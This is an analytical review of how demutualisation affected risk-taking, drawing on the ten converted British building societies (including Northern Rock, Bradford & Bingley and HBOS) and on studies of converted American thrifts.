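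Options make the risky plan much more tempting. An option to buy the same 1% at its current book value of 0.05 pays 0.01 under the safe plan. Under the risky plan it pays either 0.10 or nothing, an average of 0.05. The risky plan therefore makes the option worth five times as much, compared with 25% more for the shares, and a manager with the option would risk a job worth up to 0.08. A mutual's manager has neither shares nor options, so would not risk the job for these gains.

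The threat of takeover also pushes managers towards risk. An outsider could buy all the shares for 6 while the lender followed the safe plan, then switch to the risky plan and own shares worth 7.5 on average. Managers who refuse to take that risk may lose control to someone who will. Nobody can buy a mutual this way, because members cannot sell their votes and the managers decide whether to sell the institution. The converted British societies had some protection from takeover for up to five years, so under this theory, share options should have affected their behaviour before the fear of a bid did.

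Some evidence separates the effect of shareholder pressure from the effect of being a company. Sharma and Banerjee cite a 1990 study by Saunders and colleagues of American banks, all of which had shareholders. During the relative deregulation of 1979–82, banks controlled by shareholders took more risk than banks controlled by managers. Managers of a company may well dislike risk as much as managers of a mutual do, and *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1997) includes managers' risk aversion in its account of how banks behave. On this view, conversion has its full effect on risk-taking only when shareholders can overcome that aversion.

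Rasmusen's model also helps explain why large mutuals are the most likely to convert. Perks do not grow in proportion to a bank's size, but the value of shares and options does, so managers of a large mutual gain more by converting than managers of a small one, while the perks they give up are not much larger.

Some of the extra risk may be worth taking. Suppose the lender could choose a growth plan that pays 108 or 98 with equal chance. The plan pays 103 on average, depositors always get their 95, and the shareholders' average gain rises from 6 to 8. A mutual's manager might turn it down because the manager would gain nothing from it. Simons describes this as the efficiency case for conversion, in which mutual managers choose safe but less profitable investments and shareholders push them towards riskier, more profitable ones. A rise in risk after conversion is therefore not enough to establish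 risk-shifting. One also has to know whether the risks paid off on average, and who bore the losses when they didn't.

### What holds shareholders back

A profitable bank is worth more than its current assets, because its customers, reputation and market share will bring in profits for years. Economists call this extra value the bank's franchise value, or charter value, and the owners lose it if the bank fails. Suppose the franchise is worth *F* to the shareholders in the example. They get 6 + *F* from the safe plan and 7.5 + *F*/2 from the risky one, so they choose the safe plan if *F* is more than 3.

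Competition can also reduce this restraint. Keeley tested whether growing competition had lowered the charter values of American banks and so led them to take more risk and hold less capital. Sharma and Banerjee cite a 1999 study by Cebenoyan and colleagues in which thrifts with low charter values took more risk in 1986–88, when regulation was loose. Competition in British mortgage lending from the early 1980s affected mutuals and converted societies alike, so it complicates comparisons of lending before and after conversion.

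Franchise value, the value of a lender's expected future profits, should restrain shareholders more than members. Shareholders can sell their claim on those profits at any time, so anything that endangers the profits lowers the share price today, whereas members who leave a building society get nothing for its future. Conversion therefore gives the owners a new reason to be careful, and could in principle make a very profitable lender safer.

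Shareholders also become more careful if they expect no rescue, and the American savings and loan crisis provides a test of this. Until 1989, the government's insurer often kept failed thrifts open with financial help. The agency that replaced it could only sell or close them. Sharma found that shareholder-owned thrifts then moved more of their assets than mutuals did into securities, which are fairly safe. Sharma estimates that without the change, the shareholder-owned thrifts would have lent another $2.14 billion and held $4.5 billion less in securities.

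This supports the theory, but imperfectly. The same thrifts slightly increased their construction lending and direct investment in real estate, both of which are risky. Congress also tightened regulation in 1989, and comparing the two kinds of thrift removes the effect of the new rules only if the rules affected both kinds equally.

Finally, the law can forbid the risky plan. Bennett, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in 1984, compared restrictions on what insured banks may own to protective terms in a bond contract, and thought stricter enforcement would remove much of the subsidy to risk. Limits on British building societies' lending and funding restricted risk in a similar way until a society converted, but still left plenty of room for risky home loans.

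### When conversion should raise risk

By these arguments, conversion should raise risk most when the following conditions hold. They apply to any firm with outside owners, though AI labs may not meet all of them.

1. The firm has little capital, so its owners can lose far less than a failed gamble would cost.
2. The people who would bear the rest of the loss can't see the risk, or have no reason to charge for it or leave, perhaps because they have insurance or expect a rescue.
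3. The owners have no valuable franchise to lose.
4. Conversion ties managers' pay to the share price or exposes them to takeover, and these gains and threats outweigh their fear of losing their jobs.
5. Riskier options exist, and the law and the regulators allow the converted firm to take them.
6. The firm was solvent and cautious beforehand. A mutual close to failure may already be gambling, in which case conversion has less caution to remove.

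Low capital and deposit insurance give a mutual's members much the same incentive to take risks as they give a company's shareholders, so they cannot by themselves explain why risk-taking changes at conversion. For an insured lender, the more likely causes are the managers' new incentives and the firm's new legal freedom.

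## What the ten converted building societies did and how they ended

After converting, the typical society borrowed more from financial markets and moved slightly away from home loans, but for the first five years it stayed within the limits that still applied to mutuals. Northern Rock eventually went far beyond them. Its funding markets froze in August 2007, and five weeks later it needed emergency support. Alliance & Leicester, Bradford & Bingley and Halifax's parent company, HBOS, lost their independence over the following sixteen months.

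### How the converted societies compare with other lenders

Early research focused mostly on Northern Rock, the most dramatic case. Shiwakoti and colleagues studied all ten converted societies from 1987 to 2007 and paired each with a mutual and a large bank that had a similar return on assets in the year before the conversion. Changes that affected every lender, such as the recovery of the housing market in the mid-1990s, should also appear in the paired lenders' results.

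The table gives medians for the three years before and the three years after each conversion. Return on equity is profit before tax as a percentage of the owners' capital. Provisions are the money a lender sets aside each year for loans it expects to go bad.

| Median | Converted, before | Converted, after | Mutual, before | Mutual, after | Banks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail share of funding | 74.8% | 69.0% | 78.9% | 77.0% | 67.8% |
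| Home loans, share of commercial assets | 93.6% | 91.2% | 95.2% | 97.7% | 22.1% |
| Loans per £100 of deposits | £114 | £120 | £108 | £111 | £96 |
| Provisions, share of commercial assets | 0.17% | 0.11% | 0.26% | 0.08% | 0.48% |
| Equity and reserves, share of total assets | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Return on equity | 22.4% | 26.0% | 16.1% | 13.6% | 28.5% |
| Interest margin | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
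| Running costs, share of net income | 56.6% | 48.0% | 57.1% | 60.3% | 62.3% |

Funding changed most clearly. The retail share of funding fell by almost 6 percentage points at the converted societies and by about 2 at the mutuals, so roughly 4 points of the fall are attributable to conversion. The gap kept widening, and over the first five years after conversion the median retail share was 66.8% at the converted societies and 75.4% at the mutuals.

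These changes were modest compared with what the law allowed. A converted society with a 67% retail share got about a third of its funds from other sources, and a mutual could legally get half. Home loans made up 89% of the converted societies' commercial assets over those five years, well above the 75% minimum for mutuals. So the typical converted society's early changes would also have been legal for a mutual. Its managers chose to use more of the freedom that mutuals already had. This fits the theory that conversion changed their incentives, though it might also reflect differences between the societies that existed before conversion.

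Provisions are the study's most direct measure of loan risk. They fell in both groups as the housing market recovered, but much further at the mutuals, which had started with higher provisions. The converted societies therefore went from setting aside less than the mutuals to setting aside more. Over five years, median annual provisions were 0.14% of loans at the converted societies and 0.06% at the mutuals. Shiwakoti and colleagues interpret this as evidence that shareholder ownership leads to more risk. The difference is statistically significant but small, at 8p a year for every £100 lent.

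Capital weakened more slowly. The converted societies' ratio of equity and reserves to assets hardly moved in the first three years, but the five-year median was 4.5%, lower than at the mutuals (5.2%) or the banks (4.7%). Dividends help to explain this. The converted societies' return was 26% before tax, or about 18% after corporation tax of about 30%. Their retained profit was only 9.3% of their capital, so about half of their after-tax profit was going to shareholders. The same calculation for the mutuals gives 9.5% after tax and 9.4% retained, so they kept almost all their profit.

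Before conversion, the converting societies held capital equal to 4.9% of assets, compared with 5.5% at the societies that stayed mutual. But analysts reported in 1999 that the converting societies had stronger capital bases. The analysts may have used the regulatory capital ratio, which gives safer loans less weight, whereas Shiwakoti and colleagues divided capital by total assets. If the simpler ratio is the better guide, the converting societies had somewhat more incentive to gamble from the start than the analysts implied.

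The converted societies' higher return on equity came mostly from wider interest margins rather than greater risk. Multiplying return on equity by the capital ratio gives a rough profit of £1.29 per £100 of assets at the converted societies and 73p at the mutuals. If the converted societies had held as much capital as the mutuals, their return on equity would still have been about 24%. Their interest margin was 2.0%, against 1.3% at the mutuals, because they charged borrowers more or paid savers less, which cost customers money whether or not the lender took extra risk.

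Shiwakoti and colleagues conclude that conversion did not make the societies more efficient. Before conversion, running costs were about 1.35% of assets at both the converting societies and those that stayed mutual. Afterwards they were still 1.35% at the converted societies but had fallen to 1.0% at the mutuals, a difference that might partly reflect higher pay for directors. The converted societies had lower costs relative to income, as the table shows, and that difference is also statistically significant. But a wider interest margin lowers this ratio by raising income, without reducing running costs.

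### How much the comparison can support

Shiwakoti and colleagues compared the converted societies before and after conversion on twenty measures, and only eight changed significantly. Loan write-offs, one of the eight, fell from 0.22% of commercial assets to 0.09%, but they warn that the early 1990s were a bad time for housing, so some improvement was likely anyway. Growth did not change significantly. In the three years after conversion, the mutuals' assets grew slightly faster (13.8% a year) than the converted societies' (12.1%). Northern Rock's very fast growth was therefore unusual even among the converted societies.

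Statistical significance also means less here than usual, because the tests treat each society's annual observations, up to three in each three-year window, as independent. A society that relies heavily on wholesale funding one year will probably do so the next, so thirty observations from ten societies contain much less information than one observation from each of thirty societies would.

Four of the ten converted societies sold themselves to other companies and did not operate independently after conversion, so their buyers decided what they did next. For most measures, the data cover 156 of a possible 210 annual observations for the converted group and nearly all of those for the mutuals. The missing years probably come mainly from societies that stopped publishing separate accounts, which would make the later averages depend increasingly on those that floated.

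The matching is also weak. Return on assets is measured before interest costs, as in Shiwakoti's study of pay, so the typical figure of about 6% mainly reflects interest rates. The matching also doesn't account for size. Over the whole period, the converted societies had average assets of £58 billion and the mutuals £12 billion. Before converting, the converts already relied less on retail savers, lent more per pound of deposits and earned a higher return on equity. These differences were all statistically significant, and the converts may simply have been more ambitious organisations.

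The regression analysis doesn't settle the matter. Its estimate for the converted societies' return on assets after conversion is positive and significant, but Shiwakoti and colleagues describe this first as superior performance and, a few lines later, as a sign of deterioration.

According to the paper's conclusion, loans just before the financial crisis were 400% of deposits at the converted societies, 126% at the mutuals and 115% at the banks. The 400% figure appears nowhere else in the paper and is far above the converted societies' five-year median of 125%. Only a few converted societies remained by then, so a single extreme lender could raise the average a lot. The paper gives Northern Rock's ratio as 321% in 2006 and just over 850% in the year it failed.

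Northern Rock's 850% ratio of loans to deposits must date from after savers withdrew their money. *Reflections on Northern Rock* (Shin 2009) gives the bank's retail deposits in June 2007 as £24.4 billion and its total assets as £113.5 billion. Even if every asset had been a loan, the ratio would have been only 466%. If the 400% average includes Northern Rock's 850%, it partly reflects the bank run. The converted societies did depend on markets more than the mutuals did, but the 400% average is a poor guide to how much more.

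### Northern Rock's growth

Northern Rock was formed from the merger of two building societies in north-east England, founded in 1850 and 1865, and it floated in October 1997. Its assets grew from £17.4 billion in June 1998 to £113.5 billion in June 2007, or 23.2% a year. Adam Applegarth, its chief executive in 2007, said it had been growing by about 20% a year for 17 years, which would put the start of its fast growth around 1990, well before it converted.

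Conversion changed how Northern Rock could fund its growth. Its retail deposits rose by only about 10% a year after June 1998, and their share of its liabilities fell from 60% to 23%. A building society with £24.4 billion of retail savings and a 50% ceiling on wholesale funding could have raised £48.7 billion in total, whereas Northern Rock had raised about £105 billion. As a mutual, it would have had to stay less than half that size or attract far more savings, probably by paying savers more.

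Northern Rock raised most of the difference through securitisation, which means selling investors the right to the income from a pool of loans. The bank assigned mortgages to a trust called Granite. Companies linked to the trust sold notes to investors and passed the proceeds back to the bank, and homeowners' mortgage payments went towards paying the noteholders. In the 2005 issue that Shin describes, the safest notes, which had first claim on the money, paid 0.04 percentage points more than LIBOR, a benchmark rate for lending between banks. The riskiest paid 0.50 points more than LIBOR.

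Northern Rock also sold covered bonds, which are long-term debts backed by a separate set of mortgages, and borrowed directly from banks and other institutions. Applegarth said about half of its wholesale borrowing was for less than a year. Mortgages typically last for decades, so the bank had to keep finding new lenders to replace the old ones.

Northern Rock's interest rates did not match either, because most of its borrowing followed LIBOR while most of its lending followed the Bank of England's official rate. Applegarth said in June 2007 that the gap between the two had recently reached 0.69 percentage points, which cut into profit. Klimecki and Willmott report that Northern Rock issued a profits warning on June 27 but also raised its medium-term targets, and that most analysts still recommended buying or holding the shares. Its net lending in the first half of the year was £10.7 billion,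 47% more than in the same period of 2006.

### The run and the nationalisation

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas closed three funds that had invested in risky American mortgages. Short-term lending between banks almost stopped. Northern Rock held almost no such mortgages, but it borrowed from the same institutions as the firms that held them. It warned its regulator, the Financial Services Authority, on August 13. The authorities spent the next month looking for a private solution, possibly a takeover. Northern Rock had also planned to sell about £5 billion of new Granite notes in September, but it found no buyers.

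The BBC reported at 8.30 p.m. on Thursday, September 13 that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The Bank confirmed it at 7 a.m. the next day, and long queues formed outside branches, according to the timeline in the *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*. Savers had good reason to queue, because the compensation scheme fully covered only the first £2,000 of a deposit, plus 90% of the next £33,000. Savers withdrew £4.6 billion in a few days, about a fifth of all deposits. On Monday, September 17 the Treasury promised to guarantee their money, which ended the queues, but they took out another £4.4 billion by the end of the month.

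The ordinary savers on television were not the first to leave. Shin compares where Northern Rock's money came from before and after the run:

| Source of funds | June 2007 | December 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Securitised notes | £45.7bn | £43.1bn |
| Other wholesale funding | £26.7bn | £11.5bn |
| Retail deposits | £24.4bn | £10.5bn |
| Covered bonds | £8.1bn | £8.9bn |
| Bank of England loan | none | £28.5bn |

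He argues that professional lenders brought the bank down by declining to renew their short-term loans, and that savers reacted to the announcement a month later. Savers who used branches withdrew less than others. Branch deposits fell by 46% between the end of 2006 and the end of 2007, while postal, telephone, internet and offshore deposits fell by 56%.

Shin thinks others exaggerate the role of securitisation, because the notes were fairly long-term and holders could not suddenly demand their money back. Only 23% of the notes outstanding at the end of 2005 came due in 2006. This is a good point about the timing of the collapse, but securitisation was still partly to blame. Without the notes, Northern Rock could not have grown nearly so large, and its plans for September depended on selling more of them.

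The Treasury looked for a private buyer for Northern Rock until February 2008. It rejected the two final bids because they would have left taxpayers with much of the risk, and nationalized the bank on February 22. The National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) estimates that the guarantees had covered up to £51 billion of the bank's debts. The Treasury thought that letting the bank become insolvent might cost taxpayers between £2 billion and £10 billion and would leave savers without their money for months.

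Northern Rock kept making risky loans while taxpayers supported it. Its "Together" mortgages let customers borrow up to 125% of a home's value. Between September 2007 and February 2008 it made over £1.8 billion of these loans, about 30% of its new mortgage lending, up from 26% earlier in 2007. This looks like risk-shifting by owners with little left to lose. But the bank made about £1 billion of the loans to honour earlier commitments, and it tightened the terms in October and November.

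The loan book was also weaker than it had looked. By the end of 2008, Together mortgages were about 30% of the book but accounted for half of the arrears and three quarters of the repossessions. Northern Rock had been reassured by its reported arrears, which were less than half the industry average. But the National Audit Office found that it had been capitalising arrears (adding missed payments to the loan balance) much earlier than other lenders. When the bank stopped this in May 2008, its reported arrears rose to a level similar to other lenders'. It lost £1.4 billion that year. The bank failed in 2007 for lack of cash, but a mutual with the same mortgages would also have faced heavy losses.

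The Treasury Committee blamed the directors for a "reckless business model" and said the regulator had systematically failed in its duty. The second criticism matters for the question of ownership because a bank had no fixed limit on wholesale funding and depended on supervisors to notice when it had too much. A building society's statutory limit would have applied even if supervisors had been inattentive.

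After nationalizing Northern Rock, the government split the bank in two. It sold the part with the savings and branches to Virgin Money at the end of 2011 and kept the rest, according to the National Audit Office's *The creation and sale of Northern Rock plc* (2012). GlobalCapital's *Old Money* puts taxpayers' loss on that sale at around £400 million.

### Bradford & Bingley

Bradford & Bingley made riskier loans than Northern Rock did. It specialised in buy-to-let mortgages, for landlords, and self-certified mortgages, for which borrowers declared their income without proving it. Klimecki and Willmott report that it sold these mortgages through Mortgage Express, a lender it had bought from Lloyds TSB in 1997. The society had therefore moved towards specialist lending three years before it converted, while its members still owned it. After converting, it went further and bought large portfolios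 of risky, high-yielding loans from General Motors.

Its use of wholesale funding is less certain. Klimecki and Willmott cite one press estimate of about 60% before 2007 and another of 42% in August of that year, after the bank had tried to reduce it. The lower figure would have been legal for a mutual and is below the 48% that Shin gives for the median large British bank at the end of 2007, though the 42% and 48% figures may be based on different definitions of wholesale funding.

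In the first half of 2007 Bradford & Bingley increased its net lending by 92%, to a record £4.5 billion, while Nationwide, the largest mutual, was cutting back. An unnamed senior figure at a shareholder-owned bank later said that Nationwide's decision had proved right, but that his own bank "would never have risked the investor fury" of doing the same. This is some of the most direct evidence that shareholders' expectations encouraged risk, but it is one anonymous remark, and bankers had an interest in blaming their shareholders.

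Once credit tightened, landlords fell behind on their payments and the bank discovered more mortgage fraud. Its profit fell from £108 million in the first months of 2007 to £56 million in the same period of 2008. It tried to raise £300 million by offering new shares at 82p, then cut the price to 55p. The private equity firm TPG agreed to buy 23% of the bank, but the deal collapsed after Moody's cut the bank's credit rating.

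On Saturday, September 27, 2008, the regulator decided that Bradford & Bingley no longer met the conditions for taking deposits. Savers withdrew £90 million that morning. RTÉ's *Bradford & Bingley nationalised* reports that weekend talks found no buyer for the whole bank, so the government took over £50 billion of mortgages and sold the savings business and branches to the Spanish bank Santander. Santander paid £612 million, according to The Irish Times' *UK lender is taken into public ownership*. The FSCS, the industry's compensation scheme, helped move 2.5 million savers' accounts.

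The scheme needed a loan of £15.65 billion to cover those deposits, and the government provided another £11.32 billion. A Bank of England press notice estimated the scheme's first interest payment at about £450 million. Other financial firms pay for the scheme, so Bradford & Bingley's failure also cost more careful lenders money. The scheme had repaid its loan by 2018, and taxpayers had recovered their £11.32 billion by May 2019, according to UK Asset Resolution's *Bradford & Bingley*. The two sums therefore show how much public support the bank needed, but greatly overstate taxpayers' final loss.

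### Halifax and HBOS

Halifax, the largest converted society, merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001 to form HBOS, which aimed for a return on equity of around 20% and a share of 15–20% in each of its main markets. *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), a report by Britain's two main financial regulators, the FCA and PRA, blames the bank's board for letting managers pursue growth without properly weighing the risks. As profit margins fell, every lending division moved into riskier business. In 2007 the board expected home lending to get harder, so it decided to rely more on corporate lending, which the bank then expanded at the peak of the property market.

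HBOS also depended heavily on wholesale funding. After the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008, HBOS could mostly borrow only overnight, and in one week it needed an extra £12.5 billion. It turned to the Bank of England for emergency support on October 1. Lloyds TSB had already agreed to buy it. The government encouraged the deal because it wanted to avoid another nationalisation, and it waived the usual competition rules. Lloyds TSB completed the takeover in January 2009.

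HBOS is weaker evidence about conversion than Northern Rock. In *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards estimated that losses in the corporate, international and treasury divisions would have made HBOS insolvent even without its funding problems. Corporate lending was the speciality of Bank of Scotland, which had never been a mutual.

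Conversion still mattered indirectly. Bank of Scotland had too few deposits for its lending, and one aim of the merger was to reduce its reliance on wholesale markets by adding Halifax's deposits. Halifax could not have merged with a listed bank on those terms as a mutual, so conversion allowed a building society's deposits to fund a commercial property lender. However, the FCA and PRA found that the merged group came to rely on wholesale funding even more.

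### How each of the ten ended

| Society | Converted | Lost independence | Owner in early 2009 | Kind of ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | 1989, floated | 2004, to Santander | Santander | Sale before the crisis, after difficulties |
| Cheltenham & Gloucester | 1995, sold | 1995, to Lloyds Bank | Lloyds | Sale at conversion |
| National & Provincial | 1996, sold | 1996, to Abbey National | Santander | Sale at conversion |
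| Alliance & Leicester | 1997, floated | 2008, to Santander | Santander | Sale under pressure in the crisis |
| Bristol & West | 1997, sold | 1997, to Bank of Ireland | Bank of Ireland | Sale at conversion |
| Halifax | 1997, floated | 2001, merged into HBOS | Lloyds | Rescue of HBOS, January 2009 |
| Northern Rock | 1997, floated | February 2008 | UK government | Nationalisation |
| Woolwich | 1997, floated | 2000, to Barclays | Barclays | Sale, apparently in good health |
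| Birmingham Midshires | 1999, sold | 1999, to Halifax | Lloyds | Sale at conversion |
| Bradford & Bingley | 2000, floated | September 2008 | UK government; Santander for savings and branches | Nationalisation |

Four societies were sold at conversion. Woolwich and Abbey National were sold before the financial crisis, and Alliance & Leicester and HBOS were sold during it. The government nationalised Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley. Only HBOS, Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley clearly failed, meaning they could not have continued without emergency state help.

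The labels for Abbey National and Alliance & Leicester are debatable. Warner (2008) wrote in *Jeremy Warner's Outlook* that "management hubris" had left Abbey National in serious trouble before Santander bought it, and he described Alliance & Leicester as damaged goods a few months before its own sale. This is weak evidence of either bank's condition, because it comes from a newspaper columnist with a strong opinion about demutualization. If he was right, Abbey National got into trouble after conversion, and the 2007 crisis played no part in it.

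Shiwakoti and colleagues describe the ten as building societies "all of which subsequently failed", but their own list of takeovers doesn't support this. Cheltenham & Gloucester's members chose to sell to Lloyds, so the society's loss of independence was planned. The four societies sold in this way never tried to survive on their own, so they aren't evidence of whether a converted society was likely to do so. Woolwich was a listed company for only three years.

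Six of the ten societies floated, and four of those were still listed, either alone or as part of HBOS, when markets froze in August 2007. None of the four was independent eighteen months later. The fairest summary is therefore that all four converts that faced the crisis lost their independence, a much worse rate than three or four out of ten, though from a very small group. A softer phrase such as "failed or absorbed by 2008" hides how badly these four did, and its date is slightly wrong because the HBOS takeover finished in 2009.

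The four also had different weaknesses. Northern Rock's was its funding, Bradford & Bingley combined market funding with specialist mortgages, and HBOS lost most heavily on business lending. The evidence on Alliance & Leicester is too limited to show how much of its trouble came from its own decisions. All four had shareholders and could borrow more freely than a mutual, but this was true of every other British bank.

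Lenders in the comparison commonly lost their independence too. Shiwakoti and colleagues describe the seven banks they chose as continuing to operate, but Royal Bank of Scotland had bought one of them, NatWest, in 2000, and another, Bank of Scotland, had become part of HBOS. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, lists Royal Bank of Scotland and Lloyds TSB among the banks in which the government intervened in October 2008. Some mutuals also got into difficulty, including Dunfermline and West Bromwich. *Risk in recovery* (Cork and Summers, 2010) names these two as exceptions to the sector's generally cautious record.

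## American savings institutions before and after conversion

American thrifts provide a better test than British building societies. Only ten British societies converted, and they gained new legal freedom at the same time as new owners. Hundreds of American thrifts converted, and Balla and colleagues point out that mutual and shareholder-owned thrifts operate under the same regulations, so looser rules are unlikely to explain a change in a thrift's behaviour after conversion. The comparison is still complicated because a mutual can't sell shares in itself, so conversion brings in new money as well as new owners.

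Most of the American studies find that shareholder-owned thrifts took more risk than mutuals, and several find that risk rose after conversion. The main exception covers conversions in 1992 and 1993, when the industry was healthier and the government had stopped rescuing failed thrifts.

### Why so many thrifts converted

For most of the period from 1955 to 1974, the federal regulator banned conversions by the thrifts it insured. After it lifted the ban, the number of mutual thrifts fell from 3,856 in 1974 to 979 in 1995, and their share of the industry's assets fell from 84% to 17%. Some of that decline came from failures and mergers.

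Many thrifts converted because they were running out of capital. They had lent at fixed rates for up to thirty years but had to pay depositors current market rates. The rate on new thirty-year mortgages rose from 5.8% in 1965 to 18.4% in 1981, while thrifts continued to earn the old rates on old mortgages. Crofton and colleagues give the example of a thrift with capital worth 7% of its assets and 70% of its assets in fixed-rate mortgages. If interest rates rise by two percentage points a year for five years, its capital falls to −5% of assets within six years, even if no borrower defaults. In reality, mutual thrifts' capital fell from about 7% of assets in 1970 to about 2.5% in 1982, and to 1% in 1987 after many loans had gone bad.

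The government's response made gambling easier by letting thrifts make business and commercial property loans, and even buy property themselves. It also lowered the minimum capital requirement and allowed accounting methods that made some insolvent thrifts look solvent. Sharma cites figures showing that the newer loans and property investments grew from 11% of thrifts' assets in 1982 to 20% in 1985. When the oil price collapsed in 1986, so did property prices in the oil states, and many thrifts there failed. The FDIC's *History of the Eighties* gives an official estimate of $160.1 billion for the total cost of the crisis, including money from private sources.

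In theory, lenders with little capital and a government guarantee gain most from risk-shifting. Many American savings institutions were in that position in the 1980s, so the decade is a good period in which to look for an effect of ownership. But results from those years may overstate what conversion does to a healthy firm.

### What changed after conversion in the 1980s

*Corporate Ownership and the Thrift Crisis* (Cordell, Mac Donald and Wohar, 1993) compared mutual, shareholder-owned and converted thrifts on several measures of risk from 1981 to 1989. According to Balla and colleagues' summary, shareholder-owned thrifts were riskier than mutuals, as were thrifts that had converted before 1980, when managers faced fewer restrictions after a conversion.

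Esty, using different measures, found that profits varied more at shareholder-owned thrifts than at mutual ones between 1982 and 1988. After converting, thrifts had more variable profits and made the shift into risky assets described earlier. This change is stronger evidence than a comparison of the two types, because a thrift that had always been aggressive would also have had variable profits before it converted.

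A companion study, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty, 1997), follows two thrifts from 1983 to 1988. They were similar before 1983, and then one converted. Only after converting did it adopt a riskier strategy than the other, and it eventually failed, though its controlling shareholders still received large payouts. This is what the theory of risk-shifting predicts, but two thrifts can only illustrate the mechanism, not establish how common it was.

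*The Impact of Regulatory Changes on the Risk-Taking Behavior* (1998) reports a similar pattern among New York savings banks in 1986–91. Banks with shareholders borrowed more relative to their capital, grew faster and took more credit risk (the risk that borrowers don't repay). Closer supervision appears to have limited risk-taking after 1988.

*Hedging and Coordinated Risk Management* (Schrand and Unal, 1998) examined 81 thrifts that converted between 1984 and 1988. After converting, these thrifts reduced their exposure to changes in interest rates, partly by matching the terms of their loans and deposits more closely and partly by using derivatives. Their credit risk then rose, though more gradually than their interest-rate exposure had fallen. Schrand and Unal think the two changes were connected. A thrift knows more than outsiders do about its local borrowers, so it can expect to profit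 from lending to them, but it has no special knowledge of where interest rates will go. It therefore has reason to reduce its interest-rate risk so that it can take more credit risk.

This pattern was stronger where managers held more shares, which fits the idea that ownership changes managers' incentives. The pattern also fits the efficiency case for conversion, because the thrifts were choosing risks they expected to be profitable. Looking only at credit risk would have overstated how much riskier these thrifts became overall.

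### New England's converted savings banks

Simons compared New England savings banks that converted in 1986 and 1987 with banks that stayed mutual. Her figures for the banks' assets show how much of the gap between the two groups existed before conversion and how much opened afterwards.

| Share of total assets | Mutual, 1985 | Mutual, 1988 | Converted, 1985 | Converted, 1988 | Extra rise at converted banks |
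|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business loans | 3.7% | 5.1% | 4.8% | 7.4% | 1.2 points |
| Commercial property loans | 6.0% | 9.1% | 9.7% | 12.8% | none |
| Construction loans | 1.9% | 4.5% | 2.9% | 7.3% | 1.8 points |
| Loans on apartment buildings | 3.0% | 3.3% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 1.4 points |
| All four | 14.6% | 22.0% | 20.2% | 32.0% | 4.4 points |

By 1988 the converted banks had 10 percentage points more of their assets in these categories than the mutuals did. More than half of that gap, 5.6 points, already existed in 1985, before any of the converted banks had changed status. Simons concludes that the managers who chose to convert already had a taste for risk, and that conversion reinforced it. If the gap would have stayed the same without conversion, the remaining 4.4 points are a reasonable estimate of what conversion added.

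The converted banks also came to rely more on overnight borrowing and brokered deposits, which are savings that middlemen gather and move to wherever the rate is best. These sources reached 6.2% of the converted banks' assets in 1988, while mutuals kept them below 1% throughout. The converted banks' assets had grown by 30% in 1986 alone.

New England's property market then fell. In 1990 the converted banks wrote off 2.1% of their loans and the mutuals 0.8%. The converted banks lost about 2% of their assets that year, while the mutuals roughly broke even. Of the 468 savings institutions in New England in 1983, 15 of those with shareholders (11% of that group) and 13 of the mutuals (4%) later failed.

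The converted banks did this with plenty of capital. By 1988 their equity was 10.6% of assets, against 8.7% at the mutuals. Simons argues that the new capital encouraged risk-taking, because managers had to find high-paying investments quickly to give their new shareholders an adequate return. Economic theory suggests the opposite, that owners with more to lose should gamble less. Sharma's later work on savings and loan associations offers some support for Simons's argument. After 1989, well-capitalised associations with shareholders increased their high-risk lending more than poorly capitalised ones did, while at mutuals more capital was associated with less risk.

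Conversion can make a firm look safer and still lead it into riskier business. A large sum of new money may itself lead managers to take more risk, whoever supplies it. Simons's figures can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the change in ownership.

### Dividends from thrifts that were nearly insolvent

Shareholders can also take money out of a weak lender before it fails. Kroszner and Strahan (1996), in *Regulatory Incentives and the Thrift Crisis*, studied why private investors put nearly $10 billion into an industry with so many insolvent firms. Regulators lacked the cash to close the failed thrifts, so they needed outside capital. Kroszner and Strahan argue that regulators attracted it by letting weak mutuals convert and then pay dividends, rather than making them rebuild their capital.

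Suppose an insured thrift has assets of 100 and owes depositors 105. If it closes today, the insurer loses 5. If it first pays its shareholders a dividend of 2, its assets fall to 98 and the insurer loses 7. The shareholders gain 2 at the insurer's expense, without the thrift making any risky loan. Balla and colleagues report that Kroszner and Strahan found insolvent and nearly insolvent thrifts paying dividends during their study period, 1979–92.

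A mutual has no outside shareholders to pay, so conversion made it possible to shift losses onto the insurer this way. But the regulators chose to allow it. Lenders to ordinary companies usually include a term in the loan contract that bars the company from paying out cash when it is in trouble. Kroszner and Strahan interpret a 1991 federal law as requiring bank regulators to impose a similar restraint. The episode is better evidence of what owners do when nobody protects the creditors than of what conversion does under competent supervision.

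### Conversions that changed little

Jahera, Page and Hudson (2006) provide the main contrary evidence in *Financial Condition and Performance of Savings and Loans*. They followed 154 thrifts that converted in 1992 and 1993, for up to three years before and three years after conversion, and compared them with thrifts that stayed mutual or had shareholders throughout. They conclude that conversion by itself did not significantly change financial strategy or performance.

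The thrifts' figures look undramatic. Capital as a share of assets rose by 3.3 percentage points in the year of conversion, as expected after a sale of shares. Afterwards, mortgages made up a slightly larger share of assets, and direct investment in property and similar ventures shrank a little. Return on assets was lower three years later, so the new owners had not obviously made the thrifts more profitable.

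One exception was holdings of bonds below investment grade (those with a relatively high risk of default), which rose by 0.59 percentage points of assets in the three years after conversion. Over the three years from 1992, they rose by 0.62 points at thrifts that had shareholders throughout and by 0.05 points at mutuals. On this measure, the converted thrifts behaved like shareholder-owned ones. The amounts are small, but Jahera and colleagues acknowledge that the increase reflects some greater tolerance for risk.

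Their measures could easily have missed a larger change. They counted all mortgages together, so a thrift that replaced safe home loans with loans to property developers might have shown no change. They didn't measure how much profits varied, which is where Esty found a difference. They tested whether each group had changed, but didn't directly test whether the converted thrifts had changed more than the others. By the third year, they had data for only 63 of the 154.

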